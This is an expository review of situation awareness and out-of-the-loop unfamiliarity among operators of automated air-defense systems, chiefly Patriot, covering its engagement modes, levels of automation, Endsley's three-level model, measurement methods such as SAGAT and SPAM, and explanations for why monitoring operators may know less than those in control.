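# Situation awareness and out-of-the-loop unfamiliarity in automated air defense

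## What operators do when an air-defense system engages automatically

Situation awareness is a person's understanding of what is present, what it means and what will happen next. Out-of-the-loop unfamiliarity occurs when people know less about a situation, and about the system acting in it, because they are not taking part in control. Both are topics in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, and both matter in any job where a person watches a computer do the work. Air defense is a severe example because some systems can find, choose and fire on aircraft and missiles by themselves, and the crew may have only seconds to object. People can die if the crew wrongly stops a launch or wrongly allows one.

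Much of the public literature concerns Patriot, a ground-based missile system that the U.S. Army fielded in 1984 against aircraft and later adapted to shoot down ballistic missiles. Eighteen countries now operate it, according to *Patriot*, a reference page from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. A Patriot battery has a radar, a power plant, several launchers and an engagement control station, which is a truck-mounted shelter. Only the control station has people in it during a battle.

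In a Patriot battery's control shelter, two crew members sit at display consoles. According to *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a case study for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the tactical control officer identifies targets and decides whether to engage, and the tactical control assistant helps with identification and fires the missile. A third crew member runs the radios. At battalion level, a tactical director and an assistant oversee several batteries from a similar shelter.

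### One Patriot engagement, step by step

The U.S. Army's field manual *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987) divides an engagement into nine events, from search to kill assessment, and describes a choice between semi-automatic and automatic modes. The software has changed a good deal since, but Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of the system, describes the same two modes in *Patriot Wars*.

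The engagement begins without any human action. The computer steers the radar beam through an assigned sector of sky, and when it detects an object, it opens a track, a running record of the object's position and movement. Operators can narrow the search, but the Army advised against it because the radar may then find targets late or miss them.

To identify each track, the software then compares its position, speed, electronic emissions and response to a coded radio challenge with criteria that the crew entered beforehand. It adds points for friendly behavior, such as keeping to a safe-passage corridor, and subtracts points for suspicious behavior, such as entering a prohibited zone. Every few seconds it totals the points and labels the track a friend, an assumed friend, an unknown or a hostile. A valid reply to the most secure challenge makes the track a "true friend" whatever its score.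 The point values come in three fixed sets, for peacetime, heightened alert and war.

Operators can overrule the computer's labels, or turn automatic identification off and label every track themselves. The U.S. Army preferred to leave it on, reasoning that the software was faster and more consistent and that operators would be free to monitor and handle special cases. The identification setting is separate from the engagement mode, so a crew that personally approves every launch may still be relying on a label the computer chose.

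The software then checks the weapons control status to determine whether it may engage the track automatically. Higher command sets this status for all or part of the area. Under "weapons free" the software may engage both hostile and unknown tracks, and under "weapons tight" only hostile ones. Under "weapons hold" it engages nothing automatically, but an operator can still fire on a hostile track manually.

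Eligible tracks go through a threat assessment. The crew has given the computer a list of defended assets, such as an airfield, each with a priority. For a track that threatens one of them, the computer works out the time to last launch:

time to last launch = time for the target to reach the asset − time for the missile to reach the target

If an aircraft were 90 seconds from the airfield and the missile needed 40 seconds to reach it, the crew would have 50 seconds in which to launch. When this margin is zero, the crew must launch immediately, and when it is negative, the aircraft could reach the airfield before the missile intercepts it. The computer ranks the most threatening tracks in a "to-be-engaged queue", which appears on both consoles.

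In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only after an operator picks a target, usually the one at the top of the queue, and presses the engage switch. In automatic mode, the computer works through the queue itself, and if it cannot engage the first target at once, it may take the next. The operators mainly watch, but they can override the computer or fire on a target they choose themselves. In *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan write that operators have about 15 seconds to reject the computer's decision. They considered this too short for a crew to sort out false targets or to contact anyone else to settle whether a target is friend or foe.

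From launch onward, the modes work the same way again. The control station sends guidance data to a launcher, which runs an automatic countdown. The radar picks up the missile in flight, and the computer steers it toward the target. In the 1987 design, the missile relayed the target's radar reflections to the ground for the final corrections, whereas the newer PAC-3 missile has its own seeker and destroys its target by hitting it. An operator can abort a missile in flight. Shutting off the radar would also destroy any missile in flight, but the operator would lose every track on the screen.

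A crew in automatic mode makes most of its decisions before any target appears, when it enters the assets, corridors, zones and identification criteria. Hawley calls the automatic mode "mostly an all-or-none operating mode", in which operators have few chances to influence what the computer does once an engagement is running, short of stopping it.

### Why Patriot has an automatic mode

An engineer at one of its main contractors told Hawley that the designers had adapted Patriot's logic for automatic engagement from Safeguard, the first operational U.S. system against ballistic missiles, which the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s. The account rests on that one conversation, but it fits the way the two systems work. Once commanders had given Safeguard permission to engage, its computer controlled most of the battle. Safeguard was designed to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at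 the edge of space, and Hawley thinks so much automation was reasonable there.

Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in airspace shared with friendly aircraft, where a computer has many more chances to mistake one object for another. Hawley took part in studies of the system from the late 1970s, which suggested that the automatic mode was unsuited to conventional air threats because the software handled unusual or ambiguous situations unreliably. When the Army fielded Patriot, it advised operators to leave the automatic mode off.

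Starting in 1988, the Army upgraded Patriot to engage short-range ballistic missiles, and in the 1991 Gulf War crews used the automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds. Hawley argues that such engagements are too complex and too quick for a person to take part in each step. By Bertuccelli's figures, detecting a launch takes about 20 seconds, verifying and identifying the target takes 10 to 60, and choosing a launcher and loading the missile's data takes another 20, for a total of 50 to 100 seconds. These steps have to fit within the incoming missile's flight time, which Bertuccelli lists as six to seven minutes for one Iraqi missile and three to four minutes for another.

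Based on those numbers, a crew facing a single missile could approve the launch itself. The case for automation is much stronger in a saturation attack, when many missiles arrive together, because each needs its own decision and the crew can attend to only so many at once. Hawley criticizes how the Army used the automatic mode but accepts that a saturation attack requires that mode.

After 1991 the Army came to rely on Patriot's automatic mode, and in 2003 Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the Army's human-factors work on the system, describes how operators gradually shifted from control toward supervision as automation was added over 25 years. No single decision marked the change, and the Army did not redesign training or procedures to match it.

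Aegis, the U.S. Navy's shipborne counterpart, offers a comparable but more flexible choice. The U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) describes it as a total weapon system "from detection to kill". According to Defense Media Network, a separate command-and-decision computer applies tactical doctrine to the picture of the surrounding sky and sea, and the ship's crew controls that doctrine. The crew writes rules, called doctrine statements, that specify what the system will do automatically about targets that meet certain conditions. A crew can therefore automate the response to one kind of threat and keep human control over the response to another. The Navy's separate Ship Self-Defense System offers a simpler choice, according to the training text *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*. It either recommends an engagement to its operators or, in automatic mode, fires.

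### Terms for dividing control

Military writers usually classify these arrangements by the human's place in a control loop, the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Don't Be Afraid of the Robots* (2019) defines a human in the loop as having a built-in means of control, a human on the loop as able to override the machine, and a human out of the loop as having little or no involvement. Patriot's semi-automatic mode puts the operator in the loop, and its automatic mode puts the operator on the loop. These labels describe designs and have no legal force of their own. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, notes that the U.S. directive on autonomy in weapons does not require a human in the loop, although officials often cite such a requirement.

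"Out of the loop" can describe an operator's role in a system's design or, in psychology, an operator who has lost track of events. Out-of-the-loop unfamiliarity refers to the second meaning. It can affect even an operator whom the design places on the loop, with a working veto.

On-the-loop control is also called supervisory control. The supervisor sets goals for an automated system, monitors it and intervenes when needed, but does not directly control it. The engineer Thomas Sheridan developed the idea while working on how to command distant spacecraft despite radio delays. He listed five things a supervisor still does, which *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) summarizes as planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening and learning from experience. For a Patriot crew, entering the defended assets is instruction, watching the queue is monitoring,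 and a veto is intervention. Sheridan also distinguished sharing control, in which human and computer handle different parts of a task at the same time, from trading it, in which one hands the task to the other. Switching Patriot to automatic for a ballistic missile is a trade, which raises the question of when and how the crew can take the task back.

Another pair of terms describes what happens if the human does nothing. Under management by consent, the machine proposes an action and waits for a human to approve it. Under management by exception, the machine acts unless a human stops it. Cummings and colleagues describe Patriot's semi-automatic mode as management by consent and its automatic mode as management by exception. If a distracted or uncertain operator does nothing, the system will hold fire in semi-automatic mode and fire in automatic mode.

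To compare systems more finely, researchers use the level of automation, which is how much of a given function the machine performs, from none to all without human approval. Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a ten-step scale in 1978. At level 1 the human does everything. At level 4 the computer suggests one action, at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it allows a limited time for a veto before acting. At level 10 it acts and ignores the human. Patriot's semi-automatic mode is close to level 5, and its automatic mode is at level 6. Hawley describes the difference between these adjacent levels as a discontinuity, which the scale doesn't show because it ranks levels without measuring how far apart they are.

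Automation can be divided into four stages, according to whether the machine acquires information, analyzes it, selects an action or carries it out. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed this division in 2000 so that designers could choose a separate level of automation for each stage. The Patriot air-defense system has examples of all four stages.

| Stage | What Patriot automates | Operator's part, semi-automatic mode | Operator's part, automatic mode |
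|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | The radar searches its sector and tracks what it finds | Monitors, and can drop a track | The same |
| Analyzing information | The software labels tracks and assesses the threat | Checks the labels, and can overrule them | The same |
| Selecting an action | The software ranks targets and, in automatic mode, chooses one to engage | Chooses the target and orders the launch | Can veto the computer's choice |
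| Carrying out the action | The launcher counts down and the computer guides the missile | Monitors, and can abort | The same |

When automatic identification is on, the two modes differ only at the third stage. The semi-automatic mode is still heavily automated, so comparing the two modes would not show how automation differs from manual work.

The degree of automation ranks systems by both the level and the stage of automation. A system ranks higher if the machine does more at a given stage or if automation extends to later stages, so Patriot has a higher degree of automation in automatic mode than in semi-automatic mode. The ranking is less obvious when one system automates more of the analysis and another automates more of the action. These distinctions matter for the argument that an intermediate level might keep operators involved without giving up the machine's speed.

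### Three claims to test

The case against leaving a crew to monitor an automated system rests on three claims. First, people who watch the system understand less of the situation than people who control it. Second, they recover more slowly when something abnormal happens, because they notice it later and take longer to resume effective control. Third, over months or years they lose the skills they would need to step in. Hawley and colleagues divide the problems of supervisory control into loss of situation awareness and skill decay, and Hawley, in a separate work, treats slow recovery as a consequence of lost awareness. Both works apply research from many kinds of automated workplace to air defense.

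Each claim needs different evidence. To test the first, researchers must measure what operators know while the automation is working properly. The second concerns return-to-manual performance, which is how well and how fast a person does a task after the automation stops or fails, so the automation has to stop or fail during the study. Short laboratory studies can reveal little about the third, because skills fade over long periods without practice. One claim can also be true without the others. For example, a crew with good displays might lose track of the air picture but regain it within seconds. A crew that has just finished months of manual drills might still miss a single wrong label during a long, quiet shift.

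## The three-level model of situation awareness and how it is measured

Fighter pilots talked about situation awareness before psychologists began to study it. In an early, purely military definition from 1987, it means knowing where enemy and friendly forces are within a volume of airspace, and where they will be shortly. Stanton, Salmon and Walker report in *State-of-the-science review of Situation Awareness Models* that the phrase hardly appeared in English-language writing before the late 1980s, and that its use then rose steeply.

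In 1988 Mica Endsley, an engineer working on fighter cockpits at the aircraft maker Northrop, published a definition of situation awareness and a technique for measuring it. Anyone comparing cockpit displays needs to know which one leaves the pilot better informed, and the results of simulated dogfights are a poor guide because a pilot can win by luck or by superior flying. Endsley published a full theory in the journal *Human Factors* in 1995. Stanton and colleagues rank that paper among the most cited in the history of their field.

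### Perception, comprehension and projection

Endsley divides situation awareness into three levels. At Level 1, perception, the operator notices the relevant objects and their current state. At Level 2, comprehension, the operator works out what those facts mean for the task. At Level 3, projection, the operator forecasts what the objects will do in the near future. Endsley keeps decisions and actions separate from all three levels because an operator can understand a situation perfectly and still choose badly.

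Limited attention restricts how much reaches level 1. An operator watching one corner of a screen may not see a label change in another. Goals steer attention, so someone guarding an airfield looks first at whatever is approaching it, but an alarm or an unexpected track can also make the operator switch goals. The operator must hold new facts in working memory, the small store for current thoughts, while combining them and thinking ahead, and a novice's working memory fills up quickly.

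Experienced operators get around that limit with mental models, learned and long-lasting representations of how a kind of system or object behaves. A person who has watched hundreds of aircraft come in to land can recognize the pattern from a few cues, fill the gaps with typical values and predict the next step with little effort. Mental models can also lead people to see what they expect. The aviation researcher Charles Billings warned in the conference proceedings *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (Garland and Endsley, 1995) that operators may reject explanations that do not fit their expectations and attribute new symptoms to a familiar cause.

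A hypothetical radar track shows how the three levels fit together. A friendly fighter is flying home to an airfield that an air-defense crew is protecting. Its broken transponder does not answer the coded radio challenge, so the computer labels it unknown. It is 60 km away and closing at 250 m/s, and would arrive in 240 seconds at that speed. At level 1, an operator reads its position, speed and label. At level 2, the operator connects these with a radio report of a damaged aircraft and concludes that the fighter is a friend coming home. At level 3, the operator expects it to slow down for landing. If it halves its speed at 30 km, it will arrive after 120 + 240 = 360 seconds.

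Errors can occur at any level. *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care in 200 cases* reproduces Endsley's classification of errors, which lists typical failures for each level. Misreading the speed as 150 m/s would be a level 1 error. The operator would then reason correctly from the wrong speed and expect the aircraft in 400 seconds.

At level 2, the operator might read every figure correctly but apply the wrong mental model and conclude that a silent aircraft heading straight for the airfield is an attacker. At level 3, the operator might know that the aircraft is friendly but assume that it will hold its speed, which Endsley calls over-projection of current trends. After 300 seconds the fighter is still 7.5 km out. The operator, who thinks it landed a minute ago, may mistake it for a new, unidentified aircraft.

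How harshly to judge the operator depends on what anyone in that position could have known. Richard Pew, a psychologist writing in the same proceedings, distinguishes ideal awareness, which experts define at leisure or with hindsight, from the obtainable ideal, which a person could reach with the information available. If nobody had passed the report of a damaged aircraft to the control shelter, even a perfect operator could not have identified the fighter. Pew considers a gap between the ideal and the obtainable ideal a design problem. For him, a gap between the obtainable ideal and what the operator actually knew suggests a need for training or a difference in ability between people.

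### How researchers measure it

The best-known measure of situation awareness is Endsley's own, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. Endsley's chapter in Garland and Endsley gives the procedure:

1. Researchers analyze the job to establish what an operator needs to know, and write questions that cover all of it.
2. Participants practice with several freezes, usually three to five.
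3. During the real trial, the simulation freezes at random moments, though not in the first three to five minutes and never twice within one minute.
4. The screens go blank, and participants answer a random selection of the questions without talking to each other. They guess if they are unsure.
5. After a fixed time, the simulation resumes from where it stopped. Freezes of up to two minutes caused no difficulty in Endsley's studies.
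6. Researchers compare the answers with the computer's record and accept any answer within a set tolerance, such as 10 miles per hour for an aircraft's ground speed. Where the computer holds no answer, an expert who has seen all the information supplies one.

If the simulation froze 60 seconds into the invented engagement, the returning fighter would be 45 km away. The operator who misread its speed would fail a question about speed, and the one who suspected an attack would fail a question about identity. The one who over-projected would answer both correctly but fail a question about arrival time. The operator who misread the speed would also get the arrival time wrong, so researchers need answers at every level to find the level where an error started.

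Random timing and random questions prevent participants from preparing. If participants know a test will cover one part of the display, they watch that part more closely, and a new display may seem to improve awareness when it has only drawn attention away from something else. Pew points out that this randomness gives a good average picture of what operators know but cannot show what they knew at one critical moment, such as just before a launch.

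Critics have long suspected that freezes, or even the expectation of one, change how people behave. Endsley tested this with six former military fighter pilots, who had flown an average of 2,800 hours. Each pilot flew 15 simulated missions against four computer-controlled enemies. In five missions the pilots knew no freeze would come, in five they knew one might come but none did, and in five the simulation stopped once for two minutes. They shot down almost the same number of enemies in all three conditions. They were slightly more likely to die in the simulation when a freeze was possible but did not come, but the difference was not statistically significant.

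With only six pilots, the test could have missed a modest effect. The analysis also treated the 90 missions as independent, without comparing each pilot's results across the three conditions, and this usually makes a small difference harder to detect.

A variant for nuclear power stations provides some evidence, though from tiny samples, that the scores reflect real knowledge. Collier and Follesø, also in Garland and Endsley, adapted SAGAT for control-room crews, who spend much of their time supervising. Their version asks how each of 35 plant measurements has changed recently, how it compares with normal and how it will change in the next few minutes, which makes 105 possible questions. Licensed operators scored better than unlicensed research staff. Among six members of staff, the scores largely matched a competence ranking the researchers had made beforehand.

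The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), which Francis Durso and colleagues developed for air traffic control, questions operators while the task continues and the screens stay on. A signal tells the operator that a question is waiting, and the operator accepts it when ready. The question then appears, and the researchers record whether the answer is right and how long it takes. They treat the delay before accepting as a sign of workload and the time taken to answer as a sign of awareness. An operator who knows the answer replies at once, one who knows where to look takes a little longer, and one who has lost track of events has to search.

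SAGAT therefore tests what an operator remembers, while SPAM also credits what the operator can quickly find on the screen. An operator who never memorized a track's altitude because it was always displayed gets the question wrong under SAGAT but answers it correctly under SPAM, perhaps a second more slowly. Stanton and colleagues cite evidence that experts' mental pictures have less detail and more structure than those of novices. If so, a test of memory for details may underrate experts.

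Self-ratings are the cheapest option. After a scenario, operators who fill in the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, or SART, rate the demands on their attention, the attention they had to give and their understanding of the situation. R. M. Taylor, who developed the scale for military aircrew, combined the three:

situation awareness = understanding − (demand − supply)

Someone who rates understanding at 6 out of 7, demand at 5 and supply at 4 scores 6 − (5 − 4) = 5. Researchers can use SART almost anywhere, including in exercises that can't be paused. But people can't report what they don't know they missed, so the operator who misread the fighter's speed might honestly rate his or her understanding at 6. Operators also fill in the form after they know how the scenario ended, and success may make them feel that they understood it all along.

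Researchers can also infer awareness from behavior. Pew describes an experiment by Busquets and colleagues in which pilots approached an airport with two runways while another aircraft seemed to be heading for the other runway. Just before the final approach, that aircraft turned toward the pilot's own runway, and the experimenters timed the pilot's reaction. Such a test is realistic and hard to prepare for, but it covers only one fact at one moment. It also doesn't separate awareness from skill, since an air-defense operator who is slow to take over from the computer may have lost track of the situation or may be out of practice.

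*Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023) notes that new systems must often maintain or improve their operators' situation awareness, but that testers have no agreed way to measure it.

### Results from simulated submarines

Some of the most relevant comparisons of these measures come from submarine track management. Like a Patriot operator, a track manager follows the contacts that sensors detect, works out what each one is doing and keeps the tactical picture accurate. The pace is slower, and a contact's location is often uncertain because submarines rely on passive sonar, which only listens.

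In *Using the situation present assessment method to measure situation awareness*, Loft, Morrell and Huf (2013) tried SPAM because interrupting the work would be inappropriate in some settings. They based their questions on a job analysis with expert submariners. Participants in the simulation decided whether to engage enemy vessels, following rules about clear firing corridors for torpedoes. They answered questions about the future more slowly and less accurately than questions about the present, as expected if projection is harder than perception.

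Two years later, Loft, Bowden and colleagues (2015) compared SPAM with SAGAT in *Situation Awareness Measures for Simulated Submarine Track Management*. Scores on both measures predicted performance, even after the researchers controlled for participants' own ratings of their workload and awareness. Only SAGAT scores predicted performance on all three tasks in the simulation. Freezing the simulation slightly increased participants' reported workload but did not harm their performance. SPAM caused no measurable disruption.

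Knowledge of contacts' past behavior predicted performance better than knowledge of the present or future. Endsley's three levels do not treat the past separately, although the nuclear researchers asked about it.

These results favor SAGAT wherever a simulation can be paused. SPAM should have the advantage of working on real equipment with real crews, and *The Impact of Uncertain Contact Location on Situation Awareness and Performance* tested this. University students did a laboratory version of the task, and expert submariners used a real submarine combat system. When the researchers made the contacts' locations less certain, the students' workload rose and their awareness and performance fell moderately. Neither the experts' awareness nor the accuracy of their picture changed.

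The students took 2.18 seconds on average to accept a question, and the experts took 20. Experts who waited longer before accepting had more accurate tactical pictures. The most likely explanation is that careful experts finished what they were doing before turning to the researchers' question, in which case the delay reflected their working habits. The time they took to answer after accepting, which is meant to measure awareness, was unrelated to accuracy.

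A 20-second wait would be a serious problem in air defense. If a Patriot crew took as long as the submariners did on average, they would answer a question asked at the start of their 15-second veto period only after that period had ended. A freeze can capture what the crew knows at such a moment, but only in a simulator.

### Is lost awareness a cause or a description?

Flach's *Situation Awareness* (1995) appeared in the same issue of *Human Factors* as Endsley's theory. Flach accepts the term as a description of something that happens when people deal with changing situations, but warns against using it as a cause. Suppose the operator in the invented example fires on the returning fighter. If an investigator attributes the shot to a loss of situation awareness, and the only evidence of that loss is the shot itself, the explanation is circular.

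Billings likewise writes that "deficient situation awareness doesn't 'cause' anything". Faulty perception, diverted attention or too little time to gather information can cause an accident, and an investigator who identifies one of these has found something to fix. Still, poor situation awareness is commonly cited as a cause. *Situation Awareness and Team Performance* cites a review of more than 200 aviation mishaps that identified a lack of situation awareness as the leading causal factor, and accident investigators sometimes list "low situational awareness" among their findings.

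Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, extend the criticism to much of the field. Their main example is complacency, the idea that people trust automation too much and stop checking it. They argue that such concepts replace one label with another, cannot be tested in a way that could prove them wrong, and are applied to situations they were never meant to describe. They suggest, as one way forward, that researchers focus less on inferred states of mind and more on how people perform.

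In 2015 Endsley reviewed two decades of criticism of her model and concluded that the criticism rested on misunderstandings. Wickens (2015), in *Situation Awareness*, agreed that the views she listed were fallacies and strongly endorsed the concept's usefulness in practice, but stressed that level 3 is challenging.

The charge of circularity applies to accident reports that infer a loss of awareness from the accident itself. Researchers avoid this problem in a well-run experiment by measuring what operators know separately from how well they perform. The two can then turn out to be unrelated, as the expert submariners' answer times were to their performance. Loft, Jooste and colleagues (2018) propose a stricter test in *Using Situation Awareness and Workload to Predict Performance in Submarine Track Management*. If awareness is a state that rises and falls within a person, a change in it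 during a task should predict how that person performs afterwards.

Even if awareness scores predicted performance, that would not prove that awareness improves it. A skilled or well-rested operator may know more and perform better without one causing the other. To show that awareness itself affects performance, an experimenter would have to change what operators know, for instance by hiding one piece of information, and see whether their performance changes.

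Dekker and Hollnagel's remedy has a weakness in automated work, because while the automation functions properly, the system performs well whatever the operator knows. Adams, Tenney and Pew observed in 1995 that good performance is possible in automated flight with minimal situation awareness. A researcher who recorded only performance would see nothing wrong until the automation failed, when it would be too late to find out what the operator had known beforehand.

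### A result without a process

Critics also object that situation awareness describes a result but not how people reach it. A wrong answer about a track's speed during a freeze shows that the operator did not know it, but not why. The operator may never have looked at the speed, may have misread it, or may have read it correctly and then forgotten it. A brighter symbol might help an operator who never looked at the speed but would not help one who forgot it.

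Smith and Hancock (1995), whose account Stanton and colleagues contrast with Endsley's, describe awareness as part of a cycle. People's knowledge directs what they look at and do, their actions change the situation, and the new situation changes what they know. If an operator unsure about the returning fighter calls a neighboring unit to ask about it, Smith and Hancock would count the call as part of being aware, but a researcher using SAGAT would record only what the operator knew when the screens went blank.

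Endsley replies that she deliberately separates the state of awareness from the process of acquiring it, and that her model includes a feedback loop between acting and gathering information. The three levels also don't have to follow in strict order, since people often use a projection to decide where to look next. This is a fair defense of the theory, but the measurement still has limits. A study that used only SAGAT could show that people who monitor know less than people who control, but not whether they had looked less, understood less or forgotten more. To separate those possibilities, researchers also need records of where people looked and what they did.

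### Whose awareness?

Endsley's model describes one person's situation awareness, but air defense takes a crew. In her extension of the model to teams, each member needs the awareness that their job requires, and where two jobs overlap, both people need the same understanding of the situation.

Stanton and colleagues treat awareness as a property of the whole system, including its machines. In their theory of distributed situation awareness, each person or device holds a partial view and passes information to others in what they call transactions. These views must be compatible for the system to do its job, but they do not have to match, and usually cannot, because people with different roles use the same information for different purposes. Stanton and colleagues cite Air France 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The aircraft's systems had lost the correct airspeed and the autopilot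 disconnected, and the pilots did not know why. An analyst who looked only at the pilots' awareness would miss the earlier loss of information in the aircraft's systems.

The returning fighter could be shot down in the same way. The crew member on the radios hears that a damaged aircraft is returning. The computer has an accurate track labeled "unknown". The tactical control officer sees the label but does not know about the radio call. All the information needed to identify the fighter is inside one shelter, and no individual has made a mistake at any of Endsley's three levels given the information each had. The fault is the missing transaction between the crew member on the radios and the tactical control officer.

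Endsley objects that displays and computers hold information but are not aware of anything, and that information a decision maker does not have is by definition not part of that person's awareness. She also warns that if awareness can be spread across a system, a designer might consider it sufficient for the facts to exist somewhere, even if they never reach the person who has to act on them. Her critics consider this a misreading of their theory, which requires that information pass between the parts of the system and that the separate views be compatible.

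Much of this dispute is about words. Both sides would agree that the radio report should have reached the officer, and Stanton and colleagues themselves conclude that no single theory is best and that researchers should match the model to the problem. In an automated air-defense system, one or two people have the power to stop a launch and a few seconds to use it, so researchers have to find out what those people know, most directly by questioning them individually. To explain why they know as much or as little as they do, researchers also have to study the radio traffic, the displays and the computer's labels.

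## Why monitoring is thought to leave an operator knowing less than controlling

The consoles in a Patriot shelter show the same queue of targets whether the crew or the computer is choosing among them, so an operator in automatic mode has about as much information as one in semi-automatic mode, and less to do. Researchers have still expected for decades that the operator who only watches will know less. They have proposed several reasons, which call for different remedies.

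### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The classic statement of the problem is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on industrial process control by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. She argued that designers automate because they consider people unreliable, then leave operators the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. The operator's remaining job is to watch the machine and take over when it fails. This is harder than the routine work the machine now does, which used to keep the operator in practice.

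An experienced operator can bring a plant's output to a new level quickly and with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and makes the output swing around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so after a long period of monitoring, an expert may control the plant like a beginner. The expert may then be unable to tell whether a swing comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy corrections. Operators also usually take over because something has gone wrong, which demands more skill than normal running.

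Knowledge also fades when people rarely use it, and Bainbridge thought that operators learn how a plant behaves only by acting on it and seeing the results. She reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Her final irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators rarely step in.

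Her paper argues from other people's studies and mostly concerns operators who have some time to think. For failures that develop within a few seconds and without warning, she considered a reliable automatic response essential. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant. A Patriot crew with 15 seconds to veto a launch is closer to that case than to a plant operator with several minutes to work out what is happening. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review with case studies from three fields, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained.

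### Losing the picture and losing the skill

Operators can lose track of the current situation within minutes, whereas they lose skills over months or years. A crew that has followed every track since midnight may know the situation perfectly and still mishandle an engagement because it has not carried one out by hand for a year. Writers often merge the two kinds of loss. Endsley's *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, a 2000 presentation to the Royal Aeronautical Society, lists both under the "out-of-the-loop performance problem".

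An operator needs information and time to regain the picture. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over at once must act on much less information.

Operators need practice to regain a skill. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift or, where that was impractical, a simulator. Hawley and colleagues likewise recommend regular simulator sessions on the parts of the job that crews no longer do routinely. Instructors cannot simulate a fault that nobody has foreseen, so for extreme situations Bainbridge wanted them to teach general strategies rather than specific responses.

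### Vigilance and reliance

One explanation for losing situation awareness is that people are bad at watching for rare events. Norman Mackworth studied this in radar operators in the 1940s. According to *Underload on the Road*, a study of partially automated driving, performance on such tasks declines mostly in the first 15 minutes and then levels off. Bainbridge concluded from Mackworth's work that even a highly motivated person cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. She added that making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

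If declining vigilance is the main cause, operators should miss more events as a watch goes on, and shorter watches should reduce the misses. The same decline should appear in manual jobs where little happens. Controlling would then protect awareness only because it usually gives the operator more to do.

In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effects of monitoring for a long time from those of having nothing to do. Twelve volunteers watched a simplified aircraft display for about 90 minutes and judged whether an autopilot's changes to altitude, speed, heading and flaps followed a rule. The gap between changes varied from 8 to 92 seconds.

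Participants responded more slowly after longer gaps, but they did not slow down as the session went on. They also moved their eyes less after long gaps, whereas their blinks became more frequent and longer over the session. This suggests that people can disengage within a minute or two, through a different process from the gradual decline in vigilance. However, the researchers excluded about a tenth of the trials because participants gave no answer, and those trials are where a lapse of vigilance would be easiest to see.

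Disengaged operators may be thinking about something else. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, reviewed the possible link between mind wandering and being out of the loop. In a later experiment, *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, they found that mind wandering did not depend on how reliable the automation was.

Another explanation is that operators stop checking a machine that has rarely failed. They may be wide awake and still have good reason to look elsewhere, having seen the software label thousands of tracks correctly. This reliance becomes complacency when the assumption that all is well is unjustified, according to the U.S. aviation incident-reporting system's definition, quoted in MITRE's *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (2021).

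*Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) gives the example of a Northwest Airlines jet that crashed at Detroit in 1987, killing all but one person on board. The crew had not set the wings correctly for takeoff, and the automatic warning they relied on to catch such mistakes failed.

If reliance is the cause, operators should catch fewer failures as the automation becomes more reliable, and should check more carefully after seeing it fail. Experimenters can set the reliability in advance, which partly answers Dekker and Hollnagel's complaint that nobody can test the idea of complacency. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable. They still caught fewer than when working manually, so a good track record cannot be the whole explanation.

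### Passive processing and lost feedback

Even an alert, skeptical operator might know less because the computer makes the decisions. A person choosing a target has to compare tracks and think about what each might do next, while someone watching the computer choose can skip that work.

Memory research gives some support to this idea. Norman Slamecka and Peter Graf showed in 1978 that people remember words better when they produce them from a clue than when they read them, which psychologists call the generation effect. Bainbridge cites related evidence that people remember information better the more they think about its meaning. In her account, a working operator's picture consists of predictions and decisions rather than raw readings, so a person who has made no decisions has less to remember. She also wonders whether operators would learn less from a display so clear that they did not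 have to think about it.

If this explanation is right, operators who pick a target before seeing the computer's choice should know more than operators who only approve that choice, even if both watch the same screen for the same time. The difference should be larger for comprehension than for perception. Kaber and Endsley apply the idea to watching a human colleague too, so a crew member who watches another do the work should show a similar loss of awareness. Semi-automatic mode would offer little protection against this loss to a Patriot operator who always fires at whatever is at the top of the queue.

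Training may contribute to passivity. Idaszak and Hulin (1989) write that passive monitoring is common when operators have learned to respond to particular signals in particular ways. If they are right, different training could make monitors more active without returning control to them.

Another explanation is that people who control something by hand learn from how it responds, and this feedback can disappear or change when a machine takes over. Kaber and Endsley describe a 1980s incident in which an engine on a Boeing 747 over the Pacific gradually lost power while the autopilot compensated, and the pilots did not notice. When the autopilot could no longer compensate, the aircraft stalled and fell thousands of feet before the pilots recovered it. Bainbridge had warned that automatic control can hide a growing fault in this way until it is too large to correct. She wanted automatic systems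 to fail obviously and to monitor for unusual trends.

Labels can also hide information. In the example of the friendly fighter with a broken transponder, an operator who saw only the word "unknown" might not realize that the main reason for the label was the missing transponder reply.

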